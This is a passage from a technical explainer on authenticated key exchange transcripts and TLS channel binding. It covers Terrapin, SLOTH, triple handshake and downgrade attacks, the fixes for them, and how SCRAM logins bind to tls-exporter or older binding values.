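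An attacker could also try to avoid these checks by making both sides use TLS 1.2. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but is asked for 1.2 must end its random value with a fixed eight-byte marker, the first seven bytes of which spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A client that supports TLS 1.3 aborts when it sees the marker. The attacker can't remove it unnoticed, since the server's signature in TLS 1.2 covers the random values. Rescorla notes that this protection does not apply to an old TLS 1.2 mode in which the client encrypts a secret to the server's RSA key, because the server signs nothing in that mode.

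### Messages outside the transcript

In SSH, the server signs a hash of only selected parts of the handshake, and either side may send optional messages that the signature does not cover. Each side counts the messages it has sent and received, and uses the counts to check the integrity of encrypted messages. One of the optional messages, IGNORE, has no effect on the receiver except to increase its count of received messages. SSH did not reset the counts when encryption began.

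The Terrapin attack exploits both decisions. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) gives an example in which both counters start at 2. The Newkeys message announces the switch to encryption.

| Event | Server's sending counter afterwards | Client's receiving counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker injects IGNORE towards the client | 2 | 3 |
| Server sends Newkeys and the client receives it | 3 | 4 |
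| Server sends its first encrypted message and the attacker deletes it | 4 | 4 |
| Server sends its second encrypted message and the client accepts it | 5 | 5 |

The server protected the second encrypted message with sequence number 4, and the client expected 4, so the attacker has deleted a message from the encrypted connection without knowing any key. It is often the message in which the server lists the extensions it supports. Without it, a client may use a weaker signature algorithm for the user's login or omit a defence that hides keystroke timing.

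*Terrapin Attack* (2023) made the flaw public and reported experiments with this downgrade and two other attacks, Rogue Extension and Rogue Session. Its internet scan found that more than 70% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable encryption mode, and more than half preferred one. These figures measure only exposure to the basic deletion. An attacker must also be able to alter traffic between client and server, and the damage depends on the software at each end.

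OpenSSH and other SSH programs responded with an option called strict key exchange. During the first handshake, a program using this option ends the connection if it receives an unexpected message, including IGNORE. The signature still covers only selected handshake data, but an attacker can no longer insert extra messages into that handshake without ending the connection. Both sides also reset their message counters to zero after Newkeys, so the handshake no longer affects the counters used for encryption. TLS 1.3 already resets its counters whenever the keys change. Both SSH programs must support strict key exchange, so updating only the server leaves connections from older clients exposed.

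TLS 1.3 also has gaps, though they are deliberate. A returning client can send early data with its first message, under keys that depend on a previously shared secret and the ClientHello. The server has not yet contributed anything to those keys, so an attacker can record and replay the message. Rescorla requires each server instance to accept such data at most once for a given handshake, but a company with fifty servers that keep separate records could still process the same order fifty times. Clients should therefore use early data only for requests that are safe to repeat.

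A client and server can hold the same transcript and still disagree about whether the client is authenticated. A server that doesn't accept a client's certificate may continue the connection and treat the client as anonymous, and TLS 1.3 has no message for telling the client this. Hoyland found with an automated prover that a participant can't always tell whether the other side considers it authenticated. An application that relies on this status therefore has to send it explicitly.

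### Hashes that are too weak or too short

A signature over a transcript hash is also valid for any other transcript with the same hash. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed, with a set of attacks they called SLOTH, that an attacker can exploit this without finding a second input for a hash that the honest parties have already fixed. Protocol designers had long argued that the attacker would need to find one, which takes about 2^n attempts with an ideal n-bit hash.

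A man-in-the-middle chooses some of the messages in both handshakes, so he needs only a collision, meaning any two inputs with the same hash. Finding one takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. For example, a client with a certificate may connect to a server that the attacker runs. The attacker opens a connection to the real server and chooses filler for his messages on both sides so that the two transcripts have the same hash. The client signs its own transcript, and the attacker presents the signature to the real server.

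Weaknesses in MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, reduced the work further:

| What the attacker must collide | Output in bits | Work for an ideal hash | Work estimated for SLOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript signed with MD5 | 128 | 2^64 | 2^39 |
| Transcript signed with SHA-1 | 160 | 2^80 | 2^77 |
| tls-unique | 96 | 2^48 | 2^48 |

Bhargavan and Leurent demonstrated the attacks on MD5 signatures and on tls-unique, the binding value that applications take from the first Finished message of a connection. The weakness in tls-unique was its length, not its hash, because older versions of TLS shortened every Finished message to 96 bits. That was enough to stop someone from guessing a MAC during a handshake, but applications used the same 96 bits to identify a connection, which requires resistance to collisions. Bhargavan and Leurent's figure for SHA-1 has since fallen to about 2^63, after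 an attack that Leurent and Thomas Peyrin carried out in 2020.

TLS 1.3 forbids SHA-1 in CertificateVerify, and its Finished value is now as long as the full hash output. Rescorla also requires the key derivation function to output at least 256 bits wherever security depends on collision resistance, so an attacker would need about 2^128 attempts to find a collision.

### Pre-shared keys and missing names

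Some devices have no certificates and authenticate each other with a key that their owner installed in advance. In TLS 1.3, this handshake contains no CertificateVerify. A MAC in the ClientHello, called the binder, shows that the client knows the key, and the Finished messages confirm the handshake. The ClientHello includes an identifier for the key, but the transcript doesn't have to identify the devices that hold it.

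In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on this mode, which they called Selfie. Alice and Bob share a key, and each can act as either client or server. When Alice's client tries to connect to Bob, the attacker redirects its messages to Alice's own server. That server has the key, so it completes the handshake, and the client treats the connection as one to Bob. If Alice then sends Bob a backup of her files, she may get confirmation that it arrived even though the only copies are still on her own machine.

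The usual defences against reflection don't stop the Selfie attack. TLS uses different keys for client and server messages, so the attacker can't return Alice's own Finished message to her, but her server computes a genuine one for him. Krawczyk suggests that a party could also check that the other side's Diffie-Hellman value differs from its own. Alice's client and server each choose their own value, so this check would pass. If the handshake used certificates, Alice would see her own name and could stop.

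If more devices share the key, any of them can pose as any other, and Rescorla notes that an outsider can redirect one honest member's handshake to a different honest member. The simplest rule is to give each key to exactly one client and one server, with fixed roles. If this is impractical, the devices can derive a separate key for each pair and direction, using both names and roles as inputs. RFC 9258 standardises a method for importing keys into TLS that can include this information.

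A certificate in the transcript does not always prevent identity misbinding. TLS also allows bare public keys and self-signed certificates with no useful name, and Rescorla warns that these may permit misbinding. For internet calls, Thomson and Rescorla reduced this risk by adding a hash of the identity statement to the handshake. If only the server authenticates, it can check that the client asked for it by the right name.

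### Signatures and keys that fit more than one owner

The standard definition of a secure signature requires only that nobody can forge a signature on a new message under an honest person's key. It doesn't guarantee that a signature belongs to one public key and one message, though designers often assume this. In the attack on the station-to-station protocol, Eve exploited this by creating a second key that verified Alice's signature.

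Automated provers usually miss these attacks because they treat each signature as if it fits only one key. In 2019, Dennis Jackson and colleagues added more realistic models of signatures to Tamarin, the prover that Hoyland used for TLS. They found new attacks on two protocols that earlier symbolic analyses had found secure: DRKey, a key distribution protocol for network routers, and WS-Security, a standard for protecting messages between web services.

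TLS 1.3 guards against key substitution by including the certificate in the signed transcript. If Eve replaces Alice's certificate with her own, she changes the data that the signature must match. To reuse Alice's signature, she would have to find a key that verifies it on a transcript containing that same key. A protocol that signs only the exchanged values should also sign the signer's public key.

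Many designs that resist quantum computers replace the Diffie-Hellman exchange with a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM). One side publishes a public key. The other uses it to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and the first side recovers the secret from the ciphertext with its private key. Normal KEM security keeps the secret from outsiders, but does not guarantee that the secret belongs to only one public key or ciphertext.

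Cas Cremers, Alexander Dax and Niklas Medinger showed how some key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs) can allow an unknown key-share attack. Alice sends Eve a ciphertext containing a secret. Eve recovers the secret and makes a new ciphertext for Bob that contains the same secret. Alice and Bob then share a key, although Alice thinks she shares it with Eve. The researchers defined a family of binding properties that describe whether a shared secret determines the public key, the ciphertext or both. Whether a KEM has one of these properties depends on whether the attacker only sees honestly made keys in use, learns the private keys, or can make malformed private keys.

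ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, binds its shared secret to the public key and the ciphertext even if the attacker learns honestly made private keys. Sophie Schmieg showed in 2024 that neither guarantee holds if the attacker can make malformed private keys. A malicious participant could therefore threaten a protocol that uses the ML-KEM secret directly as its session key and relies on it to identify the parties.

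Current hybrid handshakes in TLS 1.3 do not depend on that property. They combine ML-KEM with an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the connection stays secret if either one remains secure. The client sends its ML-KEM public key in the ClientHello, and the server returns the ciphertext in the ServerHello. The transcript hash covers both messages and is an input to every traffic key, so two connections with different public keys or ciphertexts have different traffic keys even if their KEM secrets are the same. Another protocol that uses the same hybrid must also include the public key and ciphertext in its key derivation.

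### A checklist for reviewing a transcript

1. **Complete coverage.** List everything that either side receives or changes before the handshake ends, including optional messages, version choices, public keys, KEM ciphertexts and counters. For each item, find the signature, MAC or key that depends on it. If there is none, the receiver should reject the item or reset it before encryption begins.
2. **Unambiguous encoding.** Check that no two different sequences of messages produce the same bytes. Give each field a type and a length, and make both sides hash the bytes that they actually sent or received. If they decode a message and encode it again first, they may hide a difference.
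3. **A collision-resistant hash.** Assume that the attacker chooses part of both transcripts. Use at least 256 bits of output, and look for later steps that shorten it. Check the hash inside the signature algorithm as well as the one for the transcript.
4. **Roles and identities.** Check that each party's name, or a certificate that contains it, is authenticated together with the new key. For pre-shared keys, connect a device to itself and to a third member of the group, and see whether either attempt succeeds.
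5. **Purpose labels.** Use a different label for each role, protocol and type of key. Search for other software that signs with the same private key, and make sure that nothing it signs could pass as a handshake signature.

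## Choosing a channel binding value for TLS

After a client and server agree on their handshake transcript, a login that runs above TLS needs a binding value from the connection. TLS has three standard values for general use. *Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) defined tls-unique and tls-server-end-point, and Whited (2022) added tls-exporter. (Altman and colleagues also defined tls-unique-for-telnet, which applies only to TELNET, an old remote login protocol.) A new design should normally run over TLS 1.3 and use tls-exporter. Reviewers will still find the other two in older systems, and the attacks on tls-unique explain why tls-exporter comes with conditions.

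### tls-unique

tls-unique is the first Finished message of the latest handshake on a connection. In TLS 1.2, that message normally contains 12 bytes:

```
verify_data = PRF(master_secret, finished_label,
                  Hash(handshake_messages))[0..11]
```

TLS 1.2 computes each Finished message with its key derivation function, PRF, using the master secret and the label "client finished" or "server finished". The two sides also derive their connection keys from the master secret. In a full handshake, the client sends its Finished message first. In a resumption, which reuses the master secret of an earlier session to avoid a new key exchange, the server sends its first. An application that uses the first Finished message as its channel binding value therefore has to know which kind of handshake took place. It also needs a library that lets both the client and the server read the Finished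 messages.

The value should identify a single connection, and it is available even when the server has no certificate. Altman and colleagues had to change its definition because the first implementer had built something different from the registered version, which used the client's Finished message from the first handshake on the connection. The old and new definitions agree only if the connection has had just one handshake, and that handshake was a full one.

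Under the new definition, the value changes whenever the two sides renegotiate. If they renegotiate after the client has computed its proof but before the server checks it, a legitimate login fails. A server must therefore not request a renegotiation while a user is logging in.

tls-unique has two security problems. Its 96 bits are too few to resist the SLOTH collision attack, and a go-between could make the value equal on two resumed connections. The IETF did not define tls-unique for TLS 1.3.

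### tls-server-end-point

tls-server-end-point is a hash of the server's certificate:

```
tls-server-end-point = Hash(server_certificate)
```

The input is the certificate exactly as the server sends it, byte for byte, without the authorities' certificates that may follow it. The choice of hash function depends on how the authority signed the certificate:

| Hash function in the certificate's signature algorithm | Hash function for the binding value |
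|---|---|
| MD5 or SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
| Any other single hash function | The same function |
| None, or more than one | The value is undefined |

The server's key type doesn't matter. If the authority signed with SHA-384, both sides must use SHA-384, even if the server signs handshakes with SHA-256. The last row is a problem for newer algorithms such as Ed25519, because an Ed25519 certificate doesn't specify a separate hash function. If two libraries each choose one, they may compute different values and reject a legitimate login.

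The client needs only the server's certificate, which most libraries provide. The server must know which certificate it sent, because it may hold several for different names. The server does not resend its certificate when a session is resumed, so both sides must remember it from the original session. Connections that use only a pre-shared key installed in advance, or no authentication, have no certificate to hash.

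The tls-server-end-point value is the same on every connection made with a given certificate, so an attacker who obtains the server's private key can reproduce it. Altman and colleagues recommended tls-unique by default but made an exception for applications that often run behind proxies, because existing proxies could support tls-server-end-point without new software.

### tls-exporter

An exporter derives extra secret values from a connection's keys for use by the application. Whited based the new binding value on exporters because TLS libraries already widely offered them. The application supplies the label "EXPORTER-Channel-Binding", an empty context and a length of 32 bytes. In TLS 1.3, as Rescorla specifies it, the computation is:

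```
exporter_secret = Derive-Secret(main_secret, "exp master",
                                ClientHello ... server Finished)

tls-exporter = HKDF-Expand-Label(
    Derive-Secret(exporter_secret, "EXPORTER-Channel-Binding", ""),
    "exporter", Hash(""), 32)
```

TLS 1.3 derives its application keys from the main secret. The inner Derive-Secret step produces a separate secret for each label, so applications that use different labels get unrelated values. The outer step adds the context and sets the output length.

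Small mistakes in the exporter's inputs make legitimate logins fail. The label is 24 bytes long, without the zero byte that ends a C string. In TLS 1.2, an empty context and no context give different values, so the application must explicitly pass an empty one. TLS 1.3 treats the two alike. It also has a separate exporter for early data, which applications should not use here because its secret covers only the ClientHello.

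The ordinary exporter secret covers every message from the ClientHello to the server's Finished, including the server's certificate and signature. The client sends its certificate, signature and Finished message later, so they do not affect the value.

A company might give each laptop a certificate and also ask employees for a password. A login code bound to tls-exporter shows that someone who knows the password is at the other end of the connection, but the code would be the same if the laptop had sent a different certificate or none. The server can check the certificate separately on the same connection, but the code is not evidence that both sides agree on which certificate the laptop used. If a protocol needs that evidence, its designer should add a hash of the client's certificate to the data the login authenticates.

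Whited also points out that the value identifies only the connection, so two logins on the same connection share it, and an attacker may be able to replay a message from one in the other. Whited therefore permits only one login per connection and requires the application to close the connection when the protocol above TLS ends. The value does not have to stay secret, and applications must not use it as a key.

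### How the triple handshake attack defeated tls-unique

Altman and colleagues reasoned that a go-between could not make the Finished messages on two connections match. *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed how to do it.

A client connects to Eve's server, and Eve connects to the real server. In TLS 1.2's RSA mode, the client chooses a secret and encrypts it to the server's public key. Eve decrypts the secret, encrypts it again for the real server, and forwards each side's random value to the other. Older TLS computed the master secret from only that secret and the two random values, so both connections have the same master secret. Their Finished messages still differ because the transcripts contain different certificates.

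Later, the client resumes its session with Eve, who resumes hers with the server and forwards every message. This shorter handshake contains no certificates. The transcripts and Finished messages are now identical on both connections. The attack is named for its three handshakes, the third of which is a renegotiation.

Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, repaired this by putting the transcript into the key:

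```
session_hash  = Hash(ClientHello ... ClientKeyExchange)
master_secret = PRF(pre_master_secret,
                    "extended master secret", session_hash)[0..47]
```

The hash covers the certificates, so Eve's two connections get different master secrets, and she can no longer make a resumption match.

### Using these values with TLS 1.2

Without the extended master secret extension, tls-exporter fails even earlier than tls-unique. The TLS 1.2 exporter computes its output from the master secret, the label, the two random values and the context. Eve has made all of these the same on both connections by the end of the first full handshake, when the Finished messages still differ. Whited therefore defines tls-exporter for TLS 1.2 only if the handshake produces a unique master secret, which the extension ensures. Renegotiation must also be off.

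Supporting the extension does not protect two sides that resume an old session set up without it. If the client now offers the extension, Bhargavan and colleagues require the server to refuse the resumption and, if it continues the connection, to run a full handshake. A client or server that accepts a full handshake without the extension must not export keys for a login. If it accepts a resumption without the extension, it must not use tls-unique.

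tls-server-end-point still works against the triple handshake attack. After the resumption, the client's session record contains Eve's certificate and the server's contains its own, so the two hashes differ.

A protocol that moves from TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 may lose some protection, because the tls-exporter value no longer changes with the client's certificate. It does on TLS 1.2 because the extended master secret covers the client's certificate, if there is one, though not the signature that proves possession of its key. The IETF notice of RFC 9846 lists the specification of the extended master secret extension as obsolete, but software that still accepts TLS 1.2 needs the extension.

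### What a binding value has to guarantee

After the triple handshake attack broke one set of binding values, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Pironti (2015) worked out what any such value must guarantee and tested TLS, SSH and IKEv2 against that requirement. They studied compound authentication, in which several protocols run together to show that the same peer took part in all of them.

The definition applies to a party, Alice, who completes a series of protocol runs. If her peer in at least one run used a credential that the attacker does not hold, and that run's secrets have not leaked, then the same honest peer must have taken part in every run, in the opposite role and with the same parameters and keys as Alice.

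A single sound credential is therefore enough to protect the whole series. In the café, the password was sound, so the definition requires the mail program to have been at the other end of the TLS connection too. It wasn't, so the combination doesn't meet the definition. Even if a server's private key has leaked, the definition requires that the attacker still be unable to log in as an honest user.

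It is realistic to assume that some credentials are bad. *Verified Contributive Channel Bindings for Compound Authentication*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Bhargavan and Pironti, lists ways this happens without theft, including users ignoring warnings and applications not checking the server's name.

Bhargavan and colleagues call the general form of the triple handshake attack a channel synchronization attack. In this attack, two honest parties have the same binding value but disagree about some parameter, such as the server's identity. The attacker can then forward a login from one connection to the other, and the binding check passes.

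### Forcing two Diffie-Hellman keys to match

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side contributes its own secret, which should prevent this, but a dishonest party can send a public value that makes the other side's secret almost irrelevant. For example, the powers of g = 4 modulo 43 take seven different values, and each side picks a secret from 1 to 6. Eve sits between a client and a server and sends both of them 6 instead of a proper public value. The powers of 6 modulo 43 are only 6, 36 and 1. If the client's secret is 2 and the server's is 5, both compute 36. Two randomly chosen secrets give the same result one time in three, and Eve can guess which of the three values it is.

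This is a small-subgroup attack. If the bad value has k different powers, the two keys match with probability 1/k. The receiver can detect the bad value by raising it to the power 7, the number of different powers of g. A proper value gives 1, but 6^7 mod 43 is 6. Rejecting only 0, 1 and p − 1 would not help, because 6 is none of these.

IKEv2, the current version of IPsec's key exchange, required only that simpler check from software that never reused its Diffie-Hellman secrets. Several open-source programs followed this rule and skipped the full check, although three of the standard groups contain many small subgroups. Eve could also copy the random values from one connection to the other, so if the keys matched, a proposed binding value based on the key and those random values matched too.

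Bhargavan and colleagues found the same problem with early uses of Curve25519, a popular elliptic curve for key exchange. Many implementations accepted every public value because people believed that Diffie-Hellman did not require checking them. The curve has a subgroup of size 8, which gave Eve at least a one-in-eight chance of success. TLS 1.3 now requires both sides to reject an all-zero shared secret with this curve. In SRP, a password-based key exchange, a malicious server could force the key to 1 on both of its connections.

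Poor checks were common in TLS as well. In 2014, Bhargavan and colleagues reported that all web browsers accepted p − 1 as a public value. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, about 12% of the servers that supported ordinary Diffie-Hellman also accepted it.

### Contributive values

To prevent these attacks, Bhargavan and colleagues require a binding value to be contributive, meaning that neither party can determine it alone. Eve is a party to both connections, so if she can set the value on one, she can make it match the other.

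Adding a random number from each side doesn't guarantee that two sessions will have different keys. In TLS 1.2's RSA mode, Eve could copy both numbers from one session to the other, along with the secret, because the client alone chose it. Using the transcript instead of the key does not always help, because a resumption handshake leaves out the identities from the original session. IKEv2 resumption has the same weakness. Once Eve has made the original keys match, she can forward the resumption handshake unchanged and get matching transcripts.

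The repairs therefore put more of the exchange into the key. For IKEv2, Bhargavan and colleagues proposed adding both public values:

```
session_key = KDF(g^xy, g^x, g^y, N_I, N_R)
```

KDF is a key derivation function, and N_I and N_R are the random values from the two sides. Even if Eve forces g^xy to match on her two connections, the public values differ, and so do the keys.

### Three key exchanges in SSH

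SSH already mixed a hash of the exchange into its keys, and that prevented the attacks on matching keys. It had a different problem with repeated key exchanges, which SSH recommends after an hour or a gigabyte of data. SSH tied every later exchange to the first one on the connection, but not to the one immediately before it. An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

1. The client and server connect, and the user logs in. Eve obtains the keys and the session identifier, for example through a bug at one end.
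2. The client begins a second key exchange. Eve intercepts it and answers with her own host key, since SSH allows the key to change. The session identifier stays the same.
3. The client begins a third exchange, and Eve forwards it to the real server. Both sides accept because they still have the same session identifier.

The client and server are now connected again, but they disagree about the second exchange. The client may believe that data it received from Eve came from the server. The attack depends on a leak of the first session's secrets, so it is much harder than the attacks on TLS. Bhargavan and colleagues proposed a cumulative hash to stop it:

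```
H_i           = Hash(log || host_key || e || f || K || H_(i-1))
session_key_i = KDF(K, H_i)
```

The log contains the negotiation messages, e and f are the two public values, and K is the shared secret. Each hash includes the previous one, so both sides must agree on the connection's entire history.

### What the ProVerif models found and assumed

Bhargavan and colleagues modelled these protocols in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model. Their attacker controls the network, can start any number of sessions and holds some credentials. They added a process that compares completed sessions and raises an alarm if two have the same binding value but different keys or credentials. ProVerif then checks whether the attacker can trigger the alarm.

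A connection can have any number of handshakes, so a single query could not list every run. Instead, each side kept a log of past parameters, and ProVerif checked whether the logs matched at the end. In the main results below, SCRAM is a challenge-response password login bound with tls-unique.

| Model | Values the attacker can make equal | Compound authentication |
|---|---|---|
| SSH with one key exchange and a user login | None | Holds |
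| SSH with repeated key exchanges | None | Fails if the first session's secrets leak |
| SSH with the cumulative hash | None | Holds |
| TLS with resumption, and SCRAM | Session identifier, master secret, random values | Fails |
| The same with the session hash in the master secret | None | Holds |

ProVerif took less than 22 seconds on each of these models. It rediscovered the triple handshake attack and found a variant that uses only two TLS handshakes followed by SCRAM, so disabling renegotiation isn't enough to avoid the problem.

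It also found that an SSH client and server can briefly disagree on the session identifier. This happens when an attacker opens a connection to the server and forwards a victim's first key exchange through it as a repeat exchange, as in the 2009 renegotiation attack on TLS. The client and server agree on the latest exchange, but SSH also includes the session identifier in its keys, so the first encrypted message fails. An application should therefore wait for an encrypted message to succeed before it treats the exchange as complete.

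The proofs assume perfect cryptography, in which two different transcripts never have the same hash. ProVerif could therefore find tls-unique safe once TLS used the session hash, but SLOTH showed a year later that tls-unique's 96 bits were too few. The models also assume that nobody can guess a password. They allow a user to reuse a password at an honest server and the attacker's server, but only if the two servers use different salts (random values that a server combines with the password before storing it).

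Some of the models' simplifications make the attacker stronger than a real one. The models treat every small subgroup as having size 1, so Eve always forces a match. They also leak the TLS session keys as soon as each handshake ends, and the repaired version still passed. The proofs are good evidence that the message exchange is secure, but they do not cover weak hashes, weak passwords or programming errors.

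### Two go-betweens compared

Suppose a certificate authority mistakenly issued Eve a valid certificate for the mail server's name. Her private key is different from the server's. The mail program checks the name and the authority's signature, finds nothing wrong, and logs in over its connection to Eve, who forwards the login to the real server.

The mail program computes tls-server-end-point from Eve's certificate, and the server computes it from its own, so the login fails. It also fails with tls-exporter on TLS 1.3, because the two connections have different transcripts and keys. With tls-unique on TLS 1.2, it would normally fail too, unless Eve used the resumption trick.

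This is a practical threat. In 2023, the operator of the chat service jabber.ru reported that an attacker had used certificates issued in the service's name to intercept its users' connections.

Now suppose Eve has stolen the server's private key. She can present the server's real certificate and sign handshakes with the stolen key. Both sides compute the same tls-server-end-point value, so the check passes and Eve gets into the mailbox.

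With TLS 1.3, the stolen key lets her sign but doesn't reveal the Diffie-Hellman secret between the mail program and the server. To read the traffic, she has to replace the public values and run a separate exchange with each side. The two connections then have different tls-exporter values, so the login fails.

TLS 1.2's RSA mode gives no such protection. Eve can let the handshake pass unchanged and use the stolen key to decrypt the client's secret. She can then compute the connection's keys, wait for the login and take over. Neither the extended master secret nor any channel binding value can expose her, because there is only one connection and both sides agree on its transcript.

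| Go-between and connection | tls-unique | tls-server-end-point | tls-exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid certificate, TLS 1.3 | Not defined | Detects | Detects |
| Different valid certificate, TLS 1.2 with extended master secret | Detects, apart from hash collisions | Detects | Detects |
| Different valid certificate, TLS 1.2 without it, full handshake | Detects, apart from hash collisions | Detects | Can miss |
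| Different valid certificate, TLS 1.2 without it, resumption | Can miss | Detects | Can miss |
| Server's own key, TLS 1.3 with Diffie-Hellman | Not defined | Misses | Detects |
| Server's own key, TLS 1.2 in RSA mode | Misses | Misses | Misses |

### Decision table and library support

Most login frameworks did not negotiate the type of binding value when Altman and colleagues wrote, so they told designers to fix it in advance or agree on a rule for choosing it. The following choices suit most applications:

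| Situation | Choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 runs directly between the client and server | tls-exporter | One login per connection |
| TLS 1.2 with the extended master secret | tls-exporter if the login standard permits it | Turn renegotiation off |
| An older login standard requires tls-unique | tls-unique, while planning a move to TLS 1.3 | Require the extended master secret and accept the collision risk |
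| TLS 1.2 without the extended master secret | Upgrade, or refuse the login | tls-server-end-point still detects a different certificate |
| A proxy ends TLS before the application server | tls-server-end-point, if the application can learn which certificate the proxy sent | Protect the proxy's private key |
| The server has no certificate | tls-exporter | Use TLS 1.3, or TLS 1.2 with the extended master secret |
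| The login must also confirm the client's certificate | tls-exporter and a hash of that certificate | Authenticate both in the login |

Library support favours tls-exporter. In *RFC 9266*, a feature request to Mozilla, Neustradamus asked for channel binding in NSS, the TLS library that Firefox uses. A developer replied that NSS could already compute tls-exporter through its general exporter function and that Mozilla had no plans to add tls-unique. The developer preferred tls-exporter for TLS 1.2 as well, but Whited left tls-unique as SCRAM's default for that version, so an application that follows the developer's advice may not work with existing SCRAM software.

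| Library | tls-exporter | tls-unique | tls-server-end-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | `SSL_ExportKeyingMaterial` | No planned support | Application hashes the certificate |
| OpenSSL | `SSL_export_keying_material` | `SSL_get_finished` or `SSL_get_peer_finished`, depending on who sent the first one | Application hashes the certificate |
| GnuTLS | `gnutls_session_channel_binding` | Same function | Same function |
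| Go | `ExportKeyingMaterial` | `TLSUnique`, which is empty on TLS 1.3 | Application hashes the certificate |

An exporter function may return 32 bytes even when the connection does not meet Whited's conditions. Since version 1.22, Go has by default returned an error unless the connection uses TLS 1.3 or the extended master secret extension. An OpenSSL application that accepts TLS 1.2 should itself call `SSL_get_extms_support` to check for the extension before using the value.

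## Building the value into a login and refusing to proceed without it

A binding value protects a login only if the proof covers it and the server rejects any proof with a wrong or missing value. Many systems include the value in the proof but still accept logins without it, because their operators don't want to lock out older clients. An attacker can then bypass the protection by making one side appear not to support it.

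### A bound SCRAM login

Newman, Menon-Sen and colleagues (2010), in *Salted Challenge Response Authentication Mechanism (SCRAM) SASL and GSS-API Mechanisms*, defined a password login that mail, chat, database and directory servers now use. The server first lists the login methods it accepts. If it supports channel binding, it lists SCRAM twice, for example as SCRAM-SHA-256 and SCRAM-SHA-256-PLUS, and a client that wants a bound login picks the PLUS version. The exchange has four messages, shown here with shortened random values:

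| Sender | Message | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Client | `p=tls-exporter,,n=alice,r=c8F2` | Binding flag and type, username, client's random value |
| Server | `r=c8F2k7Qz,s=W22Z,i=4096` | Both random values, salt, iteration count |
| Client | `c=...,r=c8F2k7Qz,p=...` | Binding field, both random values, proof |
| Server | `v=...` | Server's own proof |

The `c` field carries the binding value. It contains the header of the client's first message, here `p=tls-exporter,,`, followed by the 32 bytes that the client obtained from its TLS connection, all encoded as text. The client computes the proof as follows:

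```
SaltedPassword  = Hi(password, salt, iterations)
ClientKey       = HMAC(SaltedPassword, "Client Key")
StoredKey       = Hash(ClientKey)
AuthMessage     = client's first message without its header
                  + "," + server's first message
                  + "," + client's second message without the proof
ClientSignature = HMAC(StoredKey, AuthMessage)
ClientProof     = ClientKey XOR ClientSignature
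```

Hi applies HMAC many times to slow down password guessing. The server keeps only StoredKey, the salt, the iteration count and a similar key for its own proof. To check the client, the server computes ClientSignature, XORs it with the client's proof to recover ClientKey, and confirms that the hash of ClientKey equals StoredKey. The server's proof is a MAC over the same AuthMessage, which lets the client check that the server holds the user's stored key.

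AuthMessage leaves out the header of the first message, which contains the flag. The proof still covers the flag because the `c` field repeats it.

### The same login through a go-between

Suppose Eve has a certificate that the client accepts, and she forwards the login from her TLS connection with the client to her TLS connection with the server. The exporter value begins with 9d41 on the first connection and 52e0 on the second.

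| Message | At the client | At the server |
|---|---|---|
| Client's first | `p=tls-exporter,,n=alice,r=c8F2` | Identical |
| Server's first | `r=c8F2k7Qz,s=W22Z,i=4096` | Identical |
| Client's second | `c` contains 9d41… | Server expects 52e0… |

The server builds the `c` field it expects from its own connection and compares it with the one it received. They differ, so the login fails with the error "channel-bindings-dont-match".

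Eve knows both exporter values, so she can change the field to the value the server expects. The comparison then succeeds, but the server computes ClientSignature over a message containing 52e0, while the client used 9d41. The XOR therefore gives the wrong ClientKey, whose hash does not match StoredKey, so the server reports "invalid-proof". Eve cannot compute a new proof without the password or the keys derived from it.

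Newman and colleagues warn that even when the login fails, a go-between sees enough of the exchange to test password guesses on her own computer. She may soon find a weak password this way. If she has also stolen the server's stored keys, she can recover ClientKey from a single proof and log in as the user.

### How the y flag exposes a missing option

Eve may prefer to prevent the client from using binding at all. The server's list of login methods reaches the client before the login, so she can delete SCRAM-SHA-256-PLUS from it. SCRAM's three flags let the server detect this:

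| Flag | Meaning | Response of a server that supports binding |
|---|---|---|
| p | The client is using binding, with the named type | Check the value, or fail if the type is unsupported |
| y | The client supports binding, but the server did not appear to offer it | Fail the login |
| n | The client does not support binding | Continue, unless local policy requires binding |

A client that supports binding but sees no PLUS method must send y. If the server did offer one, it treats the y as a sign that somebody changed the list. If Eve changes the y to n on the way, the client's `c` field still contains `eSws`, the encoded form of `y,,`, while the server expects `biws`, the encoded form of `n,,`. If she changes the `c` field too, the proof becomes invalid, as it does when the binding value is changed.

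The y flag can't help if Eve removes every SCRAM method and leaves only PLAIN, in which the client sends the password itself. A client that accepts this gives her the password, which she can then use to make a valid bound login of her own. The client must therefore refuse to fall back, even if the server requires binding.

### Disagreement over the binding type

SCRAM does not protect the choice between tls-exporter and the other types. Newman and colleagues deliberately left that choice out of their design. Servers for XMPP, an open chat protocol, can send a list of the types they support. *SASL SCRAM Downgrade Protection* (Molitor, 2022) describes what happens if Eve replaces that list with types the client doesn't know.

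If the client sends n, Eve has removed the binding. If it sends y, the login fails safely under attack, but it also fails when an honest server and client have no binding type in common. The client could try its own types one after another, but it can't always tell a rejected type from a wrong password. Falling back to tls-server-end-point doesn't help if Eve has stolen the server's private key.

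The PostgreSQL discussion *Negotiating the SCRAM channel binding type* raised the same question of which flag to send when the database server supports one type and the client another. The chat program Conversations used to send `n` in this situation so that users could still log in to older servers. Its developer, Gultsch, changed this to `y` in *Always indicate support for channel binding in SASL header*, accepting that some logins would fail until operators updated their servers.

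Many chat programs also remember the login methods that a server offered before and refuse anything weaker, which is called pinning. Pinning can't protect the first login, and it causes an outage if an operator withdraws a method for a good reason. Molitor expects users to respond to a pinning alarm by deleting the account from the program and setting it up again, which erases the remembered methods and lets the attacker in.

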